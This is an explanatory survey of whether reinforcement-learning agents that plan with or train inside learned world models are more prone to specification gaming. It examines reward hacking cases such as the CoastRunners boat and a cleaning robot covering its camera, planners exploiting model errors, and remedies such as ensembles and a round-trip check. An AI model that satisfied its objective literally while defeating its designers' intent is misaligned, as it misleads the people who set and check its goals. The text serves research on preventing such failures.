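# Whether Agents with Learned World Models Are More or Less Prone to Specification Gaming

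## World models, planners and imperfect objectives

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes in response to actions. An agent, meaning any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, can use such a model to simulate possible futures and choose what to do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living organisms do something similar with "working models" in their minds. World models are now prominent in robotics. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), roboticists want to use them to anticipate the consequences of an action, compare candidate behaviours before trying any, and produce extra training data.

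The objective that designers give an agent rarely captures everything they want, and agents often exploit the gap. It is unclear whether a world model makes this more or less likely. An agent that can predict the results of unfamiliar actions might find loopholes it would never have found by chance, but people can also check its predictions before it acts. Learned models also contain mistakes, and an agent acting on a mistaken prediction can look to an observer much like one exploiting its objective.

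### A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and so might close its eyes instead of cleaning. This section uses the same robot, with a few invented numbers, to introduce most of the vocabulary.

At each time step, the home is in some *state*, which includes where the dirt is, where the robot is, and whether anything covers its camera. The robot receives only an *observation*, the camera image. It takes an *action* (roll forward, pick up a sock, drop a cloth over the lens), the state changes, and the robot receives a number, the *reward*. Its designers set the reward to 1 when the image shows no mess and 0 when it does. The robot's *policy* is the rule that maps situations to actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward.

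Researchers usually make early rewards count for more than late ones. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, so that the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If every reward is 1, this sum equals 1/(1−γ). That number is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

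Suppose cleaning properly takes 20 steps, with some dirt in view throughout, while dropping a cloth over the lens takes one. At γ = 0.99, cleaning earns γ²⁰/(1−γ), or about 82, and covering the lens earns γ/(1−γ), which is 99. At γ = 0.9, the figures are about 1.2 and 9. Covering the lens earns more in both cases, and its relative advantage grows as the horizon shrinks because the reward from cleaning comes later and is discounted more heavily. The fault lies in the reward the designers chose, not in the robot's calculation.

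An agent cannot follow every possible future to its end, so most agents learn a *value function*, which estimates the expected future reward from a state if the agent keeps following its policy.

### Learning with and without a model

A *model-free* agent learns its policy or value function directly from the results of its actions. A model-free cleaning robot would learn about the cloth by dropping it over the lens, perhaps by accident, and collecting the reward that followed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes model-free from model-based agents by whether the agent explicitly builds and uses a predictive model of its environment.

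The line between model-free and model-based agents is a little blurry. MR.Q, a strong recent agent for controlling simulated bodies, learns to predict the next state, but only because this gives it a useful internal representation, and it never uses the predictions to simulate a future. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count it as model-free, which seems right if the test is whether an agent uses a model's predictions to choose its actions or train its policy. *Model-based* agents do use predictions for these purposes, and current systems do so in three quite different ways.

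Some agents with world models search over action sequences each time they act. A *planner* proposes many candidate sequences, runs each through the world model, scores the predicted outcomes and keeps the best. The agent usually carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a system of the same name that works this way on real robot arms. Its largest world model has 8 billion parameters, and the training data cover 12 kinds of robot and 6,692 hours of recorded actions. A person supplies a picture of the desired end result. The system converts the picture into numerical features, predicts where each candidate sequence would lead in the same feature space, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. RoboJEPA plans towards a single goal picture, whereas its predecessor in *V-JEPA 2* (2025)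 used three in turn to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere.

A planner given a goal image uses distance to that image in place of a reward function in the usual sense, and the image is only a proxy for what the user wants. A cleaning robot given a photograph of a tidy room could make that distance very small by holding the photograph in front of its camera.

Another kind of agent simulates during training. The world model generates *imagined rollouts*, sequences of states predicted one after another, and the policy learns from these instead of from the real environment. The simulation must also supply rewards, often from a second learned predictor, as Zhu points out. Once training ends, the policy can act without simulating anything. Dreamer 4, the system in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned this way to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It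 was the first agent to do so purely from recorded play, with no access to the game during training. It also clearly outperformed OpenAI's earlier VPT agent using a hundredth of the data.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind agent that also searches when it has to act. It grows a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising branches. Its model learns to predict only the next reward, the value, and the policy that the search would recommend, whereas most world models learn to predict what the environment will look like, or some compressed version of that. Nothing requires MuZero's internal state to match the real state of the board or the screen. Even so, it equalled AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had.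 If a cleaning robot used this design, its simulated future need not contain a cloth or a lens in any form that a person could find.

Later systems in this line have moved away from that extreme. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents ScaleZero, a single model that performs tree search across 26 Atari games, 18 control tasks and four text games. ScaleZero also learns to predict its own next internal state. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes COMET, which goes further by dividing the internal state into slots, one for each object in the scene and one for the background.

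### When the score and the task come apart

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

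*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of behaviour its standard definition: the agent satisfies its objective as literally specified without achieving the outcome the designers intended. This behaviour is also called "reward hacking". The reward the agent actually receives, such as the boat's points, is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for the intended outcome. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's underside. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

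They use the term *reward tampering* for cases where the agent manipulates the objective's physical representation, for instance by taking over the computer that sets the reward. The boat did not do this. Putting the cloth over the lens is closer to tampering, because the reward function still works as written but its input no longer contains any information about the room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats a robot closing its eyes as a case of imperfect observation, separate from tampering.

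### Reward, dynamics and value

A planner's scoring rule shows where else things can go wrong. TD-MPC2, a leading agent of the kind that searches at decision time, looks three steps ahead. Chang and colleagues give its rule for any number of steps; with three, the score of a candidate sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ is

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

Here z₀ encodes the current state, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the states the world model predicts will follow. R is the predicted reward. Q is the value function, which estimates the return after the third step, assuming the policy chooses a₃ and all later actions.

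R can be wrong because the designers chose a proxy that leaves something out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot whose proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic is worth 1 under both the proxy and the true reward, but cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. In TD-MPC2, R is also a learned predictor, so it can predict the proxy incorrectly and output reward for a state where the real system would give none. Better reward design would not fix this prediction error.

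The predicted states can be wrong too. A cleaning robot's model might predict that a sweep of the arm will clear the table, when in fact the arm will knock a glass to the floor. If the camera sees the glass fall, the robot gets neither a clean room nor its reward. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when an agent chooses a behaviour because its model wrongly predicts a good score. Zholus and colleagues observed what looks like a physical case. When their robot planned with smaller models, it often opened its gripper after grasping an object and dropped it. With models of 2 billion parameters or more, the gripper stayed shut. The researchers kept the planner's settings fixed across models, except for its horizon on harder tasks.

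Errors in the value function, Q, are easier to overlook than errors in the predicted states, and Chang and colleagues found that they can do more damage. They had a planner choose MR.Q's actions, using the same search procedure as TD-MPC2. The two agents' predictions were comparably accurate, but while search helps TD-MPC2 on most of the tasks in one standard suite, it made MR.Q worse. On another set of simulated bodies, MR.Q's average score fell from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale normalised to an older model-free agent. The planner was now collecting the experience, and the value function overestimated actions that the policy preferred but that this experience covered poorly. When the researchers used the lowest of ten separate value estimates, along with some smaller changes, the score rose to 1.54.

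Poor proxies and inflated values also affect model-free agents, which have a reward and usually a value function. Individual designs vary (RoboJEPA's planner, for example, uses no value function), but the difference that matters for this comparison is that only model-based agents learn a dynamics model. That model adds a source of error, but it may also help find errors in the reward.

### More prone on what terms

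Any comparison has to hold something equal, and the verdict may depend on what.

A fair comparison must at least give both agents the same reward. A robot that plans towards a photograph and a boat that collects points have different loopholes, so a difference in their behaviour would be weak evidence about world models. If the reward is the same, an experimenter can train each agent for as long as it keeps improving and count how often it ends up in the lagoon. But the counts are hard to interpret if one agent had far more practice than the other.

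Engineers would also want to compare agents given the same amount of real data, since much of the appeal of world models is that they learn more from limited experience. They sometimes do, but not on every set of tasks. In a comparison by Schrittwieser and colleagues, using 200 million frames of each of 57 Atari games, a data-efficient version of MuZero reached a median score of 731 percent of human performance, while the best model-free agent reached 431 percent. Chang and colleagues found mixed results after a million steps of experience per task. On the set of simulated bodies mentioned above, the world-model agent TD-MPC2 scored 0.41 and MR.Q scored 1.46, but on a set of humanoid tasks TD-MPC2 scored higher, at 0.58 to MR.Q's 0.48.

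An agent that learns more from the same data gets better at whatever increases its reward, including exploiting loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one would stay closer to what the designers intended. If a planner games its reward more than a model-free agent does after equal experience, the planner may simply be the stronger learner.

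Matching the agents on capability removes that explanation. It is also the hardest condition to set up, because the proxy score is not a reliable measure of capability. The burning boat scored highly without racing well. An experimenter would have to match the agents on tasks where reward and intention agree, and only then introduce a loophole. The agents would usually differ in how much real data they had used, since the slower learner needs more to catch up.

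Whether a planner looks more prone to gaming than a model-free agent could depend on whether they are compared at equal data or equal performance. Suppose two cleaning robots each spend a week in the same flat. The planner learns enough about lenses and cloths to predict that covering its camera will increase its reward, so it covers the camera. The model-free robot still bumps into furniture and has found no way to game its reward, so at equal data the planner looks more prone to gaming. Now suppose the model-free robot needs a year to handle ordinary chores as well as the planner did after a week. By then it has had fifty times as many chances to drop a cloth on its own lens and learn from the result, so at equal performance it could look more prone to gaming than the planner.

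## How a planner turns prediction errors into bad plans

A planner chooses the candidate plan with the highest score predicted by its world model. A plan can score high because it is good or because the model overrates it, so choosing the top score favors plans the model overrates as well as good ones. The chosen plan therefore tends to turn out worse than predicted, even when the model's errors average out to zero for each candidate.

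Suppose a cleaning robot's planner compares 100 ways to tidy a room and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's prediction for each plan adds an independent error with the same distribution. The predictions therefore have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the chosen plan's predicted value averages about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Because true values and errors vary equally, each accounts for half of that prediction on average, and the chosen plan's true value averages only about 1.8.

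That is still a good result, since a random plan would be worth 0 on average and the best of the 100 about 2.5, but the planner has overestimated the plan's value by a factor of two. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is then too high by 0.85 on average.

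The overestimate grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the candidates are about equally good and the errors are independent and normal, it grows roughly as σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of candidates. As long as errors are equally large everywhere, a wider search also finds better plans. Considering 10,000 ways to tidy the room instead of 100 raises the chosen plan's true value from 1.8 to 2.7.

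Learned models usually predict well near their training data and worse far from it, so their errors are rarely this even. Suppose the robot's model is exactly right about familiar plans, but one plan in a hundred is unlike anything in its training data. These unfamiliar plans all end badly, with a true value of −2, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. The table gives the average values of the winning plan in both cases.

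| Plans compared | Equal errors: predicted value | Equal errors: true value | Errors only on unfamiliar plans: predicted value | Errors only on unfamiliar plans: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 | −1.5 |

Among 100 plans, only one is unfamiliar, and it rarely gets the top score. Among 10,000, 100 are unfamiliar, and the highest prediction in that group averages about 5.5, while the best familiar plan scores about 3.8. The planner then picks an unfamiliar plan more than nine times in ten. Searching through more plans has raised the chosen plan's predicted value but made its true value much worse. *SAFER* (2026), which presents a planner for self-driving cars, describes the same bias towards overestimated candidates, typically ones that the training data do not cover.

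The argument applies to any learned score, whether the error is in the predicted states or in the reward. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), the planner maximised a reward learned from human preferences, and harder search lowered the true return on every task but one. With a perfect reward, harder search maintained or improved the return on all but one task.

### Early evidence

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model. An attacker alters an input until a trained network gives the output they want, and a planner similarly alters a sequence of actions until the world model predicts a good result.

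One of their examples was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a model on data from a conventional controller, then searched for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan changed the valves abruptly. When they ran it, the reactor diverged from the prediction and exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kilopascals. They assumed that the agent knew its reward function exactly, so the error came only from the predicted dynamics.

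The effect depended on the task and the planner's search method. On Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the model was soon accurate enough that planners found no errors to exploit. On Half-cheetah, a simulated runner with more joints to control, the predicted rewards were much higher than the real ones. The problem was worst when the planner used gradients, which show how to change each action to raise the predicted reward. Boney and colleagues argued that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors.

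One study's remedy was a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded trajectories. Its reconstruction error is low for familiar trajectories and high for unfamiliar ones, so a planner can use that error as a penalty. On Half-cheetah, the penalty raised the average return of a sampling-based planner from 10,955 to 12,967, although results varied by around 3,000 both with and without it. A gradient-based planner averaged 12,796 with the penalty, but without it drove the simulator into unstable states and failed completely.

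Training a more accurate model may not produce better plans, because accuracy on recorded data is a weak guide to how well a planner will do with the model. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is trained to predict recorded transitions, but the planner needs accurate predictions about the plans it is comparing. They trained 1,000 models for Cartpole and 2,400 for Half-cheetah, and compared the likelihood each model assigned to real transitions with the reward a planner earned using that model. Across six data sets, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.59.

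They also showed that a small change to a model can make planning much worse. They started with a Cartpole model whose planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only the last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters, to lower that reward. It fell to 98, even though the model's likelihood slightly improved.

The mismatch persists in current models that predict from images. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trained released world models further in 18 configurations. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the planner's choices improved significantly in only seven. On one task, moving a cube with a robot arm, the error fell by 23 percent and the chosen plans were no better. This happens because a planner only compares candidate plans. If a model predicts that every plan will leave the cube two centimetres too far left, the ranking hardly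 changes, yet the usual error measure counts this mistake in full. Training can remove a lot of the error that plans share without reducing the errors that determine which plan ranks first.

### The cross-entropy method

Much of the recent evidence concerns world models that plan towards a goal picture, as RoboJEPA does. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared four search procedures for such models and found that the cross-entropy method, or CEM, worked best overall. With the settings that Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) give in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* for a widely used model called DINO-WM, it works as follows:

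1. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. It runs each sequence through the world model and computes a predicted cost, the distance between the predicted final features and those of the goal picture.
3. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It moves the centre and spread of the distribution to match those 30, and draws again.

After 30 iterations, and 9,000 predictions, the released planner returns the centre of the final distribution as its plan.

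CEM therefore applies the selection effect 30 times. Each iteration also samples candidates near the previous iteration's top-scoring plans, so overrated plans selected early can make up a growing share of later samples. A related planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), averages its candidates with weights based on their predicted cost, and in principle has the same weakness.

### Longer searches that lose working plans

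Benchmarks usually record only whether the agent reaches its goal, which hides what happens during the search. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the current plan in a simulator after every iteration. Their main example is Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. With DINO-WM and CEM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after the standard 30 and to 0.28 after 60. Over the first 30 iterations, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost, measured from where the agent ended up, began to rise.

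In one case, the predicted path reached the goal but the actual path ended on the wrong side of the wall, so the agent missed both its stated objective and the intended one.

Tian and colleagues measured how common this pattern was by counting the problems that the plan solved after some iteration but failed in its final version. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, using three released world models: DINO-WM, LeWM and the JEPA-WM of Terver and colleagues. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 percent of the problems solved after some iteration. The worst was MPPI with DINO-WM on Wall, where the final plan failed on 75 of 111 such problems. With CEM and LeWM on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, it failed on 64 of 137.

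The other six combinations lost at most 8 percent, and CEM with DINO-WM lost none on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, or on PointMaze, a navigation task. The high percentages may overstate the harm, because a borderline plan can succeed after one iteration and fail after the next without any systematic exploitation, and that counts as a loss. The overall success rate is a stricter test. It fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, a robot-arm task where CEM with LeWM lost 16 percent of its solved problems.

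Another experiment on Wall ties the decline more directly to model error. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44 percent did at iteration 20. By then, the planner was choosing between candidates mostly based on the model's errors.

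Gradient-based planners show a similar pattern. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested one that steered a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, and executed its plans from 720 saved states. The true distance to the current target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 optimisation steps, but was 23.4 after 90. Over the 90 steps, the gap between the true and predicted distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

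It is less clear whether gradient-based planning is worse than sampling. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found a growing gap between predicted and real results for a gradient-based planner and practically none for CEM. But they measured this on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found CEM to be sound, so it is weak evidence about harder cases such as Wall. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that all its planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 when planning ten steps ahead. It found no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploited the model more than sampling alone.

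### Bad plans with ordinary-looking predictions

An engineer could filter out failing plans if the model's predictions for them looked strange. Tian and colleagues tested several scores that might separate failing plans from working ones. They evaluated each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

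The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, no better than chance. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. Checking the planned actions for unusually large values worked slightly better on Wall, scoring up to 0.63, but scored at most 0.56 on Cube.

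These scores fail because they are computed from a prediction that the search has already optimised. The model predicts that good and bad plans will both end in a realistic state near the goal. On Wall, for all but one of the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

Liu and colleagues found that a model could pick the best of several ordinary plans somewhat more often than chance, but lost this ability when a search had tuned the plans to the model. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight candidate plans from each of several sources and checked how often the model picked the best of the eight. The model was right 27 percent of the time on action sequences recorded in its training data, but only 12 percent of the time on the outputs of its own gradient search, where a random choice would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

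Disagreement among several models is a common warning signal, but it can also fail to reveal prediction errors. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving agent whose predicted futures gradually lost information about obstacles. Disagreement within its ensemble identified obstacles with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

### A data error on Wall and a partial repair

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the position records it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half of the position change an action would cause. Its error on validation data looked normal, but the flaw led the search to produce plans with actions that were too large.

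When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the share of solved problems it lost fell from 52 to 5 percent. Fine-tuning on the original labels barely helped. Wall is therefore a poor guide to how often planners exploit well-made models. Four of the seven badly affected combinations were on Wall, and both world models tested there learned from the same released data set. The other three used LeWM on Cube and Reacher, which this labelling error cannot explain.

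Limiting actions to the range seen in training reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 percent but left those on Cube at 16 percent. Only 3 percent of the actions on Cube were outside that range to begin with. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues' own repair, the *round-trip check*, compares a plan's actions with the states that the model predicts for them. They train a small network on real data to look at two successive states and estimate the action that led from one to the other. During planning, this network looks at the predicted states instead. If it infers a small movement where the plan contains a large one, the plan and its prediction do not fit together. The planner then minimises

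ĉ(a) + λr(a)

where ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of plan a, r(a) is the average squared mismatch, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The check does not have to identify a bad plan on its own. It changes the planner's choice whenever

λ(r_bad − r_good) > ĉ_good − ĉ_bad

that is, whenever the bad plan's extra mismatch outweighs its misleadingly low cost.

These world models predict one state for each block of five actions. Many different blocks lead to the same state, so no network can recover the individual actions, and the round-trip check recovers only their sum. This raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that tries to recover each action and 0.61 for an ensemble penalty, which lowers the ranking of plans whose predicted outcomes differ across five models. The check also raised success on Cube from 0.64 to 0.79, and on Wall with MPPI and JEPA-WM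 from 0.56 to 0.94. It adds at most about 3 percent to planning time.

The check does not suit every planner. It did not significantly improve any of the six combinations that were already sound, and with JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Before using the check, an engineer would have to run the iteration-by-iteration test, which requires a simulator or a real environment where failed plans do little harm.

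### Failures with other causes

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. *IMWM* (2026) tested this by replacing the learned model with the real environment while keeping the rest of the planner the same. CEM's results barely improved, and on one task they got worse. With a limited number of samples, the search missed good plans even when every prediction was correct.

Yin and colleagues estimated how many reported failures a better search would avoid. They replaced the released CEM, which chooses all five actions in a block independently, with a search that chooses one action and holds it for the whole block. Failures over 1,188 episodes fell from 135 to 61 with the same world models, cost function and number of predictions. At least 55 percent of the failures were therefore avoidable without changing the model, or 38 percent at the lower end of the confidence range.

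Yin and colleagues count a failure as a search error if another search would avoid it. This share therefore includes some failures that involve model error, in which the planner reaches unfamiliar states and returns a plan that the model overrates.

Jia and colleagues separated the two causes by giving the model a plan already known to work. If the model gives this plan a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, the search failed to find it. If some candidate gets an equal or lower cost, the model evaluated the plans incorrectly. On PushT with DINO-WM, the known solution had the lowest cost in 17 of 20 failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, it did not have the lowest cost in any of 67 failures. The cost was a sound measure on Metaworld, since it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to real outcomes. When applied to predicted outcomes, its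 AUROC was 0.54.

The distinction predicts when extra search will help. With DINO-WM, quadrupling the search raised full successes on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96 but left them about the same on Metaworld, going from 45 to 43 of 112. With JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance, so the contrast between the tasks is clearer for DINO-WM.

Jia and colleagues then made the PushT models less accurate by storing their parameters with fewer bits, while keeping the tasks and planner the same. Most failures changed from missed solutions to misjudged ones. This is good evidence that the model's quality, not just the kind of task, determines how a planner fails.

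Jia and colleagues' results on Wall seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues. In 19 of 25 failures there, the model gave a scripted path through the door a lower cost than CEM's best final candidate, so Jia and colleagues blame the search. Both accounts could be right. CEM may replace a rough but workable plan with one the model overrates, without evaluating the scripted path, which the model would have ranked above both.

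Some apparent model failures have a simpler cause in how the agent judges its plans. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) points out that agents that replan after a few steps often judge a plan by its predicted final state, which they never reach. Suppose an agent plans 25 steps and executes five. The prediction for step 25 may be poor even though the model is accurate about the five steps the agent executes.

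Performance on PushT and TwoRoom, another navigation task, recovered when the planner scored each plan at the end of the part the agent would execute. Adding up costs along the way restored performance on much of a broader set of tasks. Neither change was enough on a harder version of TwoRoom in which heading towards the goal is misleading. The best planner of this type succeeded 26.5 percent of the time, while methods that used intermediate waypoints reached 78.8 to 92.7 percent.

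### What replanning repairs

An agent that replans can notice that its last plan went wrong, which makes many bad plans harmless. When Tian and colleagues let the agent on Wall plan a second time, CEM succeeded on 88% of the problems without the round-trip check and 89% with it. Replanning explains only part of this result, because the released procedure for this test also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. The check still helped on Cube, where CEM with replanning succeeded on 70% of the problems without it and 81% with it.

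Yin and colleagues counted the episodes that still failed after each plan. On Wall and PointMaze, the released planner failed in 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan and in 33 after its third. Replanning made little difference on PushT, where failures with one of the world models fell only from 23 to 19 of 150.

Extra attempts also use computation that could go into a wider search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that replanning helped in every comparison when each plan got the same amount of search. When the total amount of search was equal, a single long search on PushT solved 70 of 144 problems and replanning solved 52. After a wide search, the best-scoring candidate did about as well as a random member of the final group. The score helped find a good region but added little to the final choice among them.

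Replanning only works if the agent can recover from its mistake. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can turn round and look for the door. If a cleaning robot sweeps a glass off the table and breaks it, replanning can improve how it cleans the rest of the room but can't repair the glass.

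## Policies trained inside a learned simulator

Agents such as Dreamer 4 train their policies inside a world model rather than using it to plan each action. Training can therefore build the model's errors into the policy, and replanning cannot correct them.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration using VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom for AI research. The agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters shot from across a room. It earned a point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100, and had to average more than 750 to solve the task.

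Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in VizDoom, then trained one network to compress the images and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. They trained a policy entirely inside the second network, which simulated the game. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

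Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation harder to exploit by making it more random. Their network predicts a probability distribution over the next image, and a temperature setting controls how widely the simulation samples from it. The table shows average scores for policies trained at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
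| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so the two policies with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. The policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 did best, although its real scores had a standard deviation of 556. Higher temperatures added so much randomness that the simulation became too hard to learn from. Finding the right temperature requires testing in the real game, because the settings with the highest simulated scores produced the lowest real scores.

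The gap at the lowest temperature is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that at 0.10 the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have scored well at that setting, including one chosen at random.

### Compounding errors and a changing policy

An agent that replans starts each search from a fresh observation. A training rollout can run for hundreds of steps without one, with each predicted state becoming the input to the next prediction. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, about 90 percent of its rollouts are still correct after 10 steps, but only about 37 percent are after 100.

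Training also changes the policy, and with it the situations the model has to predict. A cleaning robot's model might learn from recordings of slow sweeps across a table. If faster sweeps earn more predicted reward, the policy will speed up until the model is predicting movements it has no data on. The model may then fail to predict the speed at which glasses start to fall.

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, found that training steers a policy towards areas where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate. This is the same selection effect that occurs with a planner, repeated over many updates. Testing the model on held-out data, the usual safeguard against overfitting, does not help much here because those data also come from the old policy.

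Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put a limit on how much a policy's real return can fall short of its return in the model:

η ≥ η̂ − 2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² − 4r_max ε_π/(1−γ)

Here η is the policy's real return, η̂ is its return in the model, and r_max is the largest possible reward. The term ε_m is the model's error on the data-collecting policy, and ε_π is how far the current policy has moved from that policy. Both are differences between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

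The first penalty grows with the square of the effective horizon. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy has not changed, and the model's error is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10 and the penalty is 1.8. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 198, which exceeds the highest possible return of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and actual models usually do better, but it shows why researchers worry about long rollouts.

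### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

Kurutach and colleagues' remedy, ME-TRPO, uses an *ensemble*, a set of models trained on the same data from different starting weights. At each step of a rollout, the algorithm picks one of them at random to make the prediction, so an exploit that works in only one model rarely succeeds. After every five updates, the algorithm tests the policy in each model separately. Soon after the share of models in which the policy is improving falls below 70 percent, it ends that round of training and collects new real data. ME-TRPO matched leading model-free methods with a hundredth of the data.

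This protection requires training and running several models. It fails when the models share a mistake, which is likely if the mistake comes from the data. A labelling error like the one on Wall would affect every model in the ensemble.

Janner and colleagues combined an ensemble with short rollouts in an algorithm called MBPO. Each rollout starts from a state that the agent really visited and continues for only k steps in the model. They derived another bound for this case, using the model's error under the current policy, ε_m′. Its penalty simplifies to

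2r_max [γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m′/(1−γ)]

As k grows, the first term shrinks because the rollouts depend less on the outdated policy that collected the data, while the second term grows because the model's errors accumulate. Going from no simulated steps to one lowers the penalty only if the model's error, ε_m′, is smaller than ε_π, the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data.

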